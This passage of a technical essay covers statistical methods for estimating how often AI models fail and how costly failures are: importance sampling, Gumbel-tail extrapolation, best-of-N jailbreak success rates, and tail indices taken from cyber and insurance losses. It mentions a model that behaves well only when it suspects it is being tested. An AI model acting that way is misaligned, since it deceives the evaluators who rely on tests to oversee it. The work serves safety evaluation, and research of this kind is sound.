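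These rates are Kaur's illustrations and don't describe any real red team. To measure q₁, a laboratory would run the same campaign against a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories often build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 probes, each informed by the last.

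A finding of "unsafe" in such a campaign is also not enough to estimate expected harm, because it usually means that the model *can* do something dangerous, not that users will trigger the behaviour at any particular rate. They might do so once a day or once a decade. Strong evidence that the model cannot do it would remove the need to estimate that rate.

### Sampling the same query thousands of times

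To estimate a failure rate rather than bound it, an evaluator needs to see failures. Angell and colleagues took the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five small models. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer. The first column uses a single "greedy" answer, for which the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment.

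| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the percentage of requests with at least one failure, so it doesn't determine the failure rate per answer. For the model at 74.0%, that rate could be as low as 0.0074%.

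Judge errors also accumulate over 10,000 answers. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one of the 10,000 answers for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The Olmo figure is somewhat reassuring because it implies that the judge wrongly flagged no more than about 2 in 100,000 of that model's answers, but the judge may make more mistakes on another model's answers.

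Sampling 3 million answers per model takes too much compute to do routinely, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activations to make it fail more often, then reweighted the failures.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some query once in 10,000 tries. A sample of 500 answers will contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. If the altered version makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, about 250 of its 500 answers are harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is (250 × 1/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4.5% of the estimate.

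Real altered models are not so uniform, but Angell and colleagues found that their estimates still matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions. It requires access to the model's weights.

Brute-force sampling is a weak check on the rarest failures, because a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average only once in 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues also left out queries for which it found no failures. Their estimates of much smaller probabilities, some below one in a billion, may be right, but the researchers had nothing to compare them with.

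The method did less well in an independent test. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with a total budget of 1,024 samples. For three categories of harmful request, with failure probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, the estimates averaged over five runs were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Plain sampling should do better, since a single run of 1,024 samples has a standard error of about 19%, 16% and 62% of the true probability.

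This may be partly because the altered model hardly failed more often than the original. In the first category it failed slightly less often, in 2.3% of its answers compared with the original's 2.6%. Finding a good altered version also takes samples, and Angell and colleagues could spread that extra sampling over hundreds of queries. For failures as common as these, an evaluator should probably just sample the original model directly.

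### Failures that the altered model misses

A stable estimate can also be badly wrong. For example, a model might fail in two ways on some query, each with a probability of 5 in a million. If the altered version fails in the first way half the time but in the second way only once in 10 million answers, an evaluator who draws 1,000 samples will see about 500 failures of the first kind, all with the same small weight, and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate will be about 5 in a million, half the true value, and repeating the exercise will give nearly the same answer with a small error bar.

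The estimator is still unbiased. Once in 10,000 such samples, a failure of the second kind appears with a weight 5 million times as large as the others and makes the estimate thousands of times too high. This is the same as the lost-database problem, except that the weights are large instead of the losses.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, designed their method to address this danger. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event, penalizing it for moving too far from the original's probabilities, and they adjust the penalty according to how uneven the weights are. They point out that the weights in a sample cannot reveal a route to failure that the sample has missed. The penalty also cannot restore a route that the training signal overlooks.

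Checking the estimates required events whose probabilities could be calculated by other means, so most of the tests concerned how often a given word or word fragment appears in a model's text. The model assigns that word or fragment a probability at every step, so an evaluator doesn't have to wait for it to appear. Adding up those probabilities until its first appearance gives an accurate reference value. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included.

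With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. That is impressive, given that plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to reach a standard error of 10%. But a word is a much easier target than "the agent deleted the customer's data", and it is still unknown how well the method would work on a failure like that.

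### Finding rare outputs without an altered model

Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. The evaluator starts many answers at once, each with equal weight, and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, the evaluator uses the model's internal activations to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. Groups that seem more likely to fail get more copies and the others fewer, while each group's total weight stays the same.

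If 2 of 100 unfinished answers look dangerous, the evaluator can copy them until there are 50 and keep a random 50 of the other 98. The 50 dangerous-looking answers split the original weight of 0.02 equally, and the other 50 split 0.98. Each failure among the dangerous-looking answers then adds 0.0004 to the estimated failure probability. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the answers, but a poor grouping makes it noisy.

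This method's errors on the three categories of harmful request were 14%, 16% and 26%, at most about half those of Angell and colleagues' method. On a small story-writing model, the best versions estimated a probability of about 1 in 80,000 to within 5% when averaged over 40 runs. But the standard deviation across individual runs was larger than the probability itself, and the gain over plain sampling was only about twofold.

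The new method's more practical advantage may be that its samples remain useful when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the old samples. This change made the event about seven times as common. The importance-sampling estimate was then 58% too low, because its altered model had concentrated on the original, narrower event. The new method's errors were between 1% and 14%.

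In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a technique from physics in which they cut an answer at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and keep or reject the new answer by a rule that favours extreme scores. After many rounds the answers move into the tail of the score distribution, and a correction recovers their original probabilities. With about as many generated tokens (word fragments) as in 4 million ordinary stories, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude below what direct sampling could detect.

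The scores, however, measured how hard a children's story is to read and how probable its text is. The method needs a score that rises gradually as an answer approaches the event, and many serious failures, such as deleting a database, have no such score because they either happen or don't. Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities and got no hits on those rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

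All these methods need to produce a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability without one, by analysing the network itself. Suppose a program that detects catastrophic actions raises an alarm only when 20 internal features are large at once, and each is large on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of an alarm is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to estimate by sampling. If they share a cause, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the features are independent.

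The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the small probability that a red team would find a catastrophe, even if it found none this time. A red team can be treated as a random process that produces inputs. The center sketches ways to start from a distribution of inputs and track the distribution of a network's activations from layer to layer. One hope is to catch a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test, since such a model will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested.

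At the time of writing, the centre's methods had not beaten importance sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that beats sampling without using any samples, but for simple networks with random weights, which are a much easier case than a trained language model.

### How much the wording matters

Even a perfect estimate of one query's failure probability may be a poor guide to that of a slightly different query. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 requests and found that rewording could change the failure probability by orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst paraphrase.

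The first of those figures is too small to verify, but the second is large enough to change the conclusion. If users chose each of the 25 paraphrases equally often, and the other 24 never failed, the average failure rate would be 1.1%. An evaluator who tested only the original wording would have reported a rate close to zero.

An evaluator therefore needs the distribution of failure probabilities across queries. Write F(t) for the fraction of queries whose failure probability is at most t. If the n queries in deployment are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of them has a failure probability above t is

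1 − F(t)ⁿ.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the paraphrased requests and predicted this chance well for the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first. It was even easier if the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both groups. An observed distribution also has no values above its maximum, so it cannot be used to predict a query worse than any in the test.

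### Extrapolating with the Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues go beyond the maximum by assuming a shape for the tail. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate the failure probability pᵢ of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each to a score, ψᵢ = −log(−log pᵢ), which spreads out the small probabilities and can take any value.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, plot the score against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high (about i/m for the ith highest), and fit a straight line.
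4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large or small observations. For many distributions, the largest values of a big sample follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of the probability of exceeding a high score is approximately linear in that score.

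Suppose the fitted line from a test of 1,000 queries gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. This tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase also shrinks the exponent by a third. The worst query in 10,000 then has a failure probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, so a deployment of 100,000 queries would contain one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

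Expected harm depends on the average failure probability as well as the highest, and the two are closely linked in this example. If the line holds throughout, the average is about 1.3 in a million, and queries rarer than 1 in 1,000 contribute roughly nine-tenths of it. A test of 1,000 queries will usually include at most two of these rare queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer per substance, which they could calculate without generating text. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

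| Forecasting the worst query | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecast too low | 34% of the time | 72% of the time |

The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method tended to overestimate the risk. It was more accurate with larger tests. When it used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

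In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. The team also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each deployment query gets a single answer. With forecasts made from 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

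The experiments never extrapolated by more than three powers of ten, because the answers had to be checkable. A laboratory with 1,000 test queries and a billion uses would have to extrapolate by six. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, which won't be true of a real deployment with inventive attackers.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes how the forecast can fail. The logarithm of the tail must stay nearly straight up to deployment scale, and it doesn't if the scores have a normal, log-normal or Pareto tail, or an upper limit. The test must also include the kinds of task that will score highest in deployment. If one kind makes up 1 query in 20,000, a test of 1,000 queries misses it 95% of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about five. The line is then fitted only to the other queries, and the forecast may be far too low. In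 one of the paper's examples with natural prompts, the highest deployment scores were above the line.

The second condition seems harder to defend. An evaluator can check whether the top ten scores lie on a straight line, but can't use those scores to detect a kind of query that was missing from the test.

### Extrapolating to more attempts

An attacker who wants a forbidden recipe can ask the same question 1,000 times and needs only one answer, so the relevant quantity is the probability that the model fails at least once in N attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict this probability from a smaller number of attempts, n, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

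They assume that failure probabilities across queries follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. A query typically survives N attempts if its failure probability is below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution the share of such queries shrinks like N⁻ᵃ, so

share unbroken after N ≈ share unbroken after n × (n/N)ᵃ.

If 40% of queries are unbroken after 100 attempts and a is 0.3, then about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000. When a is small, many queries have a tiny probability of failure on each attempt, so the unbroken share falls slowly as attempts increase.

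Feng and colleagues tried this on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Using each request's observed success rate instead gave an average error of 12.04 points, largely because that method assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. The researchers warn that the fitted parameters hold only for the chosen set of requests.

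*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the approach to new data and found that a single Beta distribution did not fit, because some requests succeeded almost every time while many others never did. One hundred attempts can't reliably distinguish a success probability of zero from one in a million, but over 10 million attempts, a request with a one-in-a-million probability would succeed about 10 times on average.

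### What a probability leaves out

A failure probability lies between 0 and 1, so its average over queries is always finite. None of these methods measures how much damage a failure does.

Model B fails on 2% of outputs. One failure in 1,000 costs $10 million, and the rest cost $100 each. Suppose an evaluator finds the ideal altered version, which fails every time and makes every failure exactly 50 times as likely. If the evaluator samples 500 outputs from it, each has a weight of 0.02, and the estimated failure probability is exactly right. But there is a 61% chance that all 500 failures cost only $100. If the evaluator then multiplies 2% by their average cost, the estimate of expected harm is $2 per use, when the true value is about $202.

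The best altered model for estimating expected harm would produce each output in proportion to its probability under the original model multiplied by its loss, so it would produce the $10 million failure almost all the time. To build it, the evaluator would already have to know which failures are expensive.

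## Judging whether severity has a finite mean

An evaluator who has estimated the probability of a harmful failure still needs the mean severity, which is infinite if the tail index α is 1 or less. The average of the observed losses can't rule out an infinite mean, so statisticians estimate α from the largest losses and judge whether α is above 1.

### Two ways to estimate a tail index

The Hill estimator relies on a property of Pareto losses: above a threshold u, the logarithm of X/u has a mean of 1/α. The evaluator takes the k largest losses, uses the next largest as u, and inverts the average logarithm:

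α̂ = k / (ln(X₁/u) + ln(X₂/u) + … + ln(Xₖ/u)).

Suppose that the five largest of 100 recorded losses are $120,000, $150,000, $200,000, $400,000 and $1.2 million, and that the sixth largest, $100,000, is the threshold. The ratios of the five losses to the threshold are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 12, and their logarithms add up to 5.15. The estimate is 5/5.15 = 0.97, which implies an infinite mean. If the largest loss had been $600,000, the estimate would have been 1.12, which implies a finite mean.

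The other common method fits a *generalized Pareto distribution* to the exceedances. It rests on a theorem that Chen and Wang cite, by which these distributions are the only possible limits for the excess over a threshold as the threshold rises (apart from degenerate cases). For a high threshold u,

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and α = 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. A ξ of zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives losses an upper limit. The evaluator chooses the ξ and β that make the observed excesses most probable.

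For the same five losses, the best generalized Pareto fit has ξ ≈ 0.68 and β ≈ $144,000. That makes α about 1.5, and the mean of the losses above the threshold is u + β/(1 − ξ), or roughly $550,000. The Hill estimate implied an infinite mean for the same data. The two methods disagree because the Hill estimator assumes an exact Pareto tail, which forces β to equal ξ × u, while the generalized Pareto fit estimates β separately. Five losses are too few for either method to be reliable. Even if the tail were exactly Pareto, the 95% interval for α from the Hill estimate would run from 0.3 to 2.0.

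Both methods also need a threshold. If it is too low, ordinary losses distort the estimate, and if it is too high, few losses remain. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1% to 5% of losses, and plotting the Hill estimate against k to look for a stretch where it stays level. The plot levels off at about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, but never levels off for a well-known set of AT&T stock data. Another popular check is to plot the mean excess over rising thresholds and look for a straight line, but this doesn't work when the mean is infinite, which is the case the evaluator is worried about.

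### How many losses the question takes

For a generalized Pareto fit to k exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k when k is large, a result that Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, uses to plan sample sizes. Suppose the true ξ is 0.9, so that the mean is finite. For a 95% interval centred on 0.9 to exclude 1, we need

k ≥ (1.96 × 1.9/0.1)² ≈ 1,400.

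If the threshold is at the top 5% of losses, that takes about 28,000 recorded losses. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| True ξ | True α | Exceedances needed to exclude ξ = 1 | Recorded losses at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 35 | 700 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 310 | 6,200 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1,400 | 28,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 5,800 | 117,000 |

These figures are somewhat low, because about half of all samples will give an estimate above the true value and an interval that includes 1. When ξ is 0.9, an evaluator needs about 2,800 exceedances, or 57,000 losses, for an 80% chance of excluding 1. If 1% of uses cause harm, collecting even 28,000 losses would require 2.8 million uses.

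The Hill estimate of ξ has a smaller standard error, ξ/√k for k exceedances, so at ξ = 0.9 about 310 exceedances would be enough for a 95% interval to exclude 1. It needs fewer exceedances because it assumes an exact power law above the threshold. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate is biased, and the narrow interval doesn't account for the bias.

### Fitting a tail to harm scores

Red teams can collect 28,000 harm scores much more easily than 28,000 losses, which makes scores an attractive substitute when fitting a tail. Zhou fitted tails to scores from four open-weight models with 3 billion to 12 billion parameters. Each model completed 30,000 prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection, and the classifier Detoxify gave each completion a probability of being toxic. Zhou wanted to know whether two models with the same mean toxicity, and the same mean over their worst tenth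 of outputs, could still differ in ξ.

Before the main runs, Zhou set five conditions for any such comparison:

1. The two models have the same mean score, within a stated tolerance.
2. They have the same mean over their worst tenth of outputs, within a looser tolerance.
3. Each has at least 500 exceedances.
4. The generalized Pareto distribution passes a goodness-of-fit test for both.
5. Each estimate of ξ moves by less than 0.05 when the threshold shifts by two percentage points either way.

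A pair that meets all five must also have confidence intervals that don't overlap, and estimates that differ by more than 0.10.

A pilot run with 2,000 prompts shows why the third condition is there. Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with and without random noise added to its numerical representation of the prompt. The estimate of ξ was 0.97 with noise and 0.69 without, a difference of 0.28, and both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. But each estimate came from only 100 exceedances, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.916 and 0.907, a difference of 0.009.

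Estimates this close to 1 would be alarming if the scores were losses. They ranged from 0.91 to 1.21 across the four models, so at face value one model had infinite mean toxicity, which is impossible because the score cannot exceed 1. Three of the four fits also failed the goodness-of-fit test. These results came from the ceiling on the score. Detoxify scores clearly toxic text just below 1, so the exceedances pile up there. When Zhou raised the threshold to the top 1%, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo, which had the heaviest apparent tail, fell from 1.21 to −1.01.

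Zhou then converted each score s to the logit scale, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no ceiling. All four fits to the top 1% passed, and the estimates of ξ were between −0.18 and 0, so the tails on this scale are light.

An analyst who checked only the top 3% threshold could still have reported a difference between Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose estimates were 0.139 apart with intervals that didn't overlap. No pair passed at any of the other four thresholds, and Qwen's estimate moved too much between neighbouring thresholds to meet the fifth condition. In the final comparison, only one of the six pairs of models matched in both mean and worst tenth. That pair's estimates differed by 0.095, and the intervals overlapped.

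This is weak evidence that the models' tails are alike, because in simulations Zhou's rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only 46% of the time. It is, however, good evidence that tails are easy to misestimate from scores. Zhou also tried a score with no upper limit, based on how improbable each completion was under another model, but the generalized Pareto distribution didn't fit those scores for any model.

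A larger sample or a better threshold wouldn't make these results informative about losses, because a tail index depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the logit of the score s has an exponential tail, so that P(logit > t) falls like e^(−λt). Then the odds s/(1 − s) have a Pareto tail with α = λ. The same outputs have a light tail on one scale and a heavy tail on the other, and neither scale is in dollars. Zhou quotes three completions that Detoxify scored within 0.003 of each other: a violent threat in a story, a football fan's rant and an account of an argument between passengers. A tail index for harm has to be estimated from the losses such outputs cause.

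### What AI incident records contain

The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm involving AI, is an obvious place to look for those costs. MIT publishes a classification of every incident in the database, in which a language model grades severity in 13 categories of harm. According to MIT, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

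Better grading wouldn't make these records usable for estimating α, though. The Hill estimator uses the ratios between losses, which severity grades don't provide. The largest losses, which matter most for the estimate, all get the top grade.

Reporting is also voluntary, and MIT warns of sampling bias. Some kinds of bias would shift the estimate of α. Suppose that a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to be reported. Over the range where this holds, the records contain too many large losses, and the estimated α is too low by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A true index of 1.2 would look like 0.9, and a finite mean would look infinite. If companies instead hide their worst accidents, the estimated α is too high. Both biases seem plausible, and a larger database with the same bias would not correct the estimate.

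### Tail indices in comparable fields

Few AI losses are on record, so an evaluator may look at other kinds of accident. Chen and Wang collected published estimates for many of them.

| Kind of loss | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Fraud detected in companies | 0.65 |
| Some wind catastrophes | about 0.7 |
| Bank operational losses, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 |
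| Marine losses of a French insurer | about 0.9 |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Most major damage insurance, default values in a Swiss solvency test | 1 to 2 |

Operational losses, which banks suffer from fraud, mistakes and system failures, are perhaps the closest to what an AI agent in an office might cause. Six of the eight business lines had an estimate below 1, but only two were significantly so. The list as a whole shows that a finite mean is not a safe default, but we can't use it to judge how common infinite-mean losses are, because Chen and Wang picked examples to show that such losses occur.

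According to Mostly Optimal's *Infinite moments*, a blog post on insurance mathematics, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision excluded infinite-mean estimates when it calibrated a proposed capital rule for operational risk. It excluded them because the resulting capital figures made no economic sense, not because of any evidence against the estimates.

### The evidence on cyber losses

Cyber losses are the closest large body of evidence, but the estimates agree less than the table's range of 0.6 to 0.7 suggests. Maillart and Sornette (2008) gave an early estimate of 0.7 ± 0.1 in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*. But they counted the personal identities lost in each breach, and ten times as many stolen records needn't cost ten times as much.

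Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, estimated both kinds of tail and found heavier ones for records than for money. Their main source, the commercial database Advisen, contained 111,253 incidents, but only 5,789 since 2001 had a known financial loss. They also used a database from the software company SAS, which covers operational losses above $100,000. The table gives their estimates of α for money. To get them, they plotted the logarithm of each loss's rank against the logarithm of its size and calculated α from the slope.

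| Source and cause | Losses above the threshold | α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious cyber | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent cyber | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| SAS, malicious cyber | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 |
| SAS, negligent cyber | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |
| SAS, other operational, malicious | 127 | 1.05 | 0.79 to 1.30 |
| SAS, other operational, negligent | 353 | 1.11 | 0.95 to 1.28 |

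Only one of the six intervals excludes 1. Lowering the threshold for the last row gives 1,179 losses, an estimate of 0.98, and an interval from 0.90 to 1.05. That is more data on large losses than anyone is likely to have for AI soon, and it still doesn't settle whether the mean is finite.

Eling and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cyber losses mostly have an infinite mean. According to Mostly Optimal, their 2025 journal article, *The changing landscape of cyber risk*, puts the indices "consistently below the threshold of 1" for all types of cyber data. The 2023 estimates for monetary losses don't support a claim this strong, since both an infinite and a finite mean are quite plausible on those figures.

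To check for selective reporting, Eling and colleagues used American laws that force organizations to disclose data breaches. If organizations had previously disclosed an unrepresentative set of incidents, the recorded losses should have changed when the laws took effect, but they mostly didn't. This is modest reassurance, because the test covers only breaches of personal data and few financial losses were known.

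Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, also used Advisen data, with 3,792 usable losses from 132,126 events. Their estimates of α varied greatly with the choice of estimator. The estimates also changed when they trimmed the largest losses, which they did because some of the huge reported sums may never have become actual losses. Depending on the method, the insurance premium for the same business ranged from affordable to prohibitive. According to Mostly Optimal, their most reliable methods gave an α of 0.1 to 0.3. At α = 0.2, a loss 100,000 times as large is only ten times as rare, which is hard to believe of company losses over any wide range.

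*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) is the clearest dissent, concluding that the mean loss is finite. It analyses damages in a database of more than 200,000 cyber complaints filed with the French Gendarmerie, using an algorithm that fits the whole distribution and finds the threshold automatically. The complaints come from individuals and companies in rural and suburban areas, so the largest corporate losses are probably missing, whereas the SAS database leaves out losses below $100,000. Both conclusions could therefore be correct for the victims each database covers.

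Other researchers prefer different models. In *Heterogeneity in cyber loss severity and its impact on cyber risk measurement*, Eling and Jung (2022) found that a Tweedie model best fits cyber losses in the financial industry. The commonly used Tweedie models have finite means. Eling and colleagues mention another study in which a gamma distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed, performed better. A good overall fit is weak evidence about the mean, because the fit depends mostly on the thousands of ordinary losses, while the mean may depend on a handful of extreme ones.

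### Borrowing a tail for AI losses

One reason to borrow loss data from outside AI is that the cost of an accident often doesn't depend on who caused it. A wiped production database costs its owner about the same whether a contractor or an AI agent typed the command. Another is that companies have to decide about AI systems now, years before they will have a loss history. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) therefore proposes "lookalike" distributions, which are taken from similar processes without AI and revised as data arrive.

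One of Perrier's two methods keeps the distribution of the older process but, with a small probability ε, draws from a heavy-tailed distribution such as the generalized Pareto instead. Experts choose ε and ξ. The heavy part adds εβ/(1 − ξ) to the mean, so the result depends heavily on ξ. With ε = 1/1,000 and β = $100,000, this addition is $200 at ξ = 0.5, $1,000 at ξ = 0.9 and $10,000 at ξ = 0.99, and it is infinite at ξ = 1. Experts probably can't judge ξ precisely enough to distinguish 0.9, 0.99 and 1.

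The other recipe starts from the older process's distribution, a Weibull in Perrier's example, and re-estimates its parameters as AI data come in. Every Weibull distribution has a finite mean, so re-estimating the parameters can't show that the mean is infinite. Perrier recommends testing the fit and switching to a heavier-tailed family if it is poor, but a Weibull will usually fit a few hundred losses well if none of them is extreme.

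The main argument against borrowing a tail index is that it describes a particular mix of accidents and safeguards, and AI may change both. For example, AI may leave many firms dependent on the same system. Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, describes how the WannaCry ransomware spread across 150 countries in May 2017 and crippled hospitals, banks and transport companies. If thousands of firms build on one AI model, a flaw in it could spread in much the same way, and the firms' losses from before they shared a model would not reflect that risk.

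The units also differ, because cyber databases record the loss per incident, while expected harm here is per use. An incident may combine 10,000 uses that each did $500 of damage, so losses per incident can have a much heavier tail than losses per use.

The choice of field may determine whether the mean is finite. The mean is infinite if losses are modeled on nuclear accidents, but mostly finite under the Swiss default values. An evaluator who borrows a tail from another field should therefore at least report the result for several fields. The choice doesn't matter if the release decision is the same for α = 0.7 and α = 1.5. Otherwise, the decision depends on an analogy with a particular field, which the evaluator should name.

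### Why AI losses might have a heavy tail

An argument about how damage arises could support one analogy over another. Maillart and Sornette make such an argument for data breaches. The largest possible breach grows roughly as an organization's size raised to the power 1.3, and organization sizes follow a power law with an index near 1. Together these imply an index of about 1/1.3 = 0.77 for breach sizes, close to the observed 0.7.

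The same reasoning can apply to AI agents. Suppose an agent's worst failure destroys a fixed share of the value of the firm that uses it. Firm sizes also have an index near 1, according to Chen and Wang, so these losses would too, even if nothing about the agent were extreme. Limiting what the agent can touch to the same dollar amount at every firm would keep the losses from growing with firm size.

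Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, suggests a mechanism inside the AI system. The loss is zero while a control parameter, such as computing resources or the intensity of an attack, stays below a critical value. Once it passes that value, the system jumps to a very different state. Random variation in the parameter then produces a distribution of losses.

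Whether this distribution has a heavy tail depends on how the loss varies with d, the distance past the critical value. If the loss falls as 1/d^r, it exceeds y when d is below y^(−1/r). The probability of this is roughly proportional to y^(−1/r), so the losses have a Pareto tail with α = 1/r, and their mean is infinite if r is 1 or more.

In Perrier's worked example, however, the size of the jump grows as the square root of d. If the loss is proportional to the jump, a very large loss requires an enormous d, so losses are heavy-tailed only if d is heavy-tailed too. Perrier's proof treats the two cases as one, which makes heavy tails look more general than they are. Perrier also gives no data for the model, and nobody has identified a heavy-tailed parameter of this kind in a deployed AI system. The model is a reason to take heavy tails seriously, but it doesn't provide a number to use in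 a calculation.

### The objection that the world is finite

Chen and Wang accept that every real loss has a cap, and therefore a finite mean, because there is only so much money in the world. They still see a use for infinite-mean models because these often fit the observed losses better, and because imposing a bound can give varying or misleading results.

A short calculation shows what they mean. For a Pareto loss with a minimum of 1, counting every loss above a cap M as M gives a mean of

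1 + (M^(1 − α) − 1)/(1 − α), for α ≠ 1.

| α | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 1 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 24 | 208 | 1,668 | infinite |
| 0.95 | 9.3 | 21 | 37 | infinite |
| 1.05 | 6.8 | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |

The cap hardly affects the mean at α = 1.5, but at α = 0.7 the mean roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the cap. Expected shortfall depends on the cap in the same way, because without a cap it is infinite whenever the mean is.

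You usually can't estimate the cap from a sample of losses. If the smallest loss is $1,000, the table's caps of 1 million and 1 billion correspond to $1 billion and $1 trillion, and the mean severity is $208,000 with the lower cap and about $1.67 million with the higher. At α = 0.7, about 1 loss in 16,000 would exceed $1 billion without a cap. A sample of 1,000 losses therefore contains none that large 94% of the time, and such a sample looks the same under either cap. Accepting the objection means replacing an infinite mean with one that could be wrong by a factor of eight, and someone might propose more extreme caps than these.

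The objection is stronger when something enforces the cap, such as a limit on an AI agent's permissions. Mostly Optimal makes a similar point about insurance, that when α is below 1, the expected payout is finite only because the policy has a limit. "All the money in the world" is also a cap, but it is far too high to keep expected harm down to a useful figure.

A low, enforced cap also makes it less important to know whether the index is above or below 1. With a cap of 1,000 times the smallest loss, indices of 0.95 and 1.05 give means of 9.3 and 6.8 times the smallest loss, a difference small enough to be acceptable for most release decisions. Without a cap, the mean is infinite at 0.95 and 21 at 1.05, and telling the two cases apart would take more than 100,000 recorded losses. Most evaluators will find it easier to limit what the model can damage than to collect that many losses.

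## When expected shortfall is finite and can be estimated

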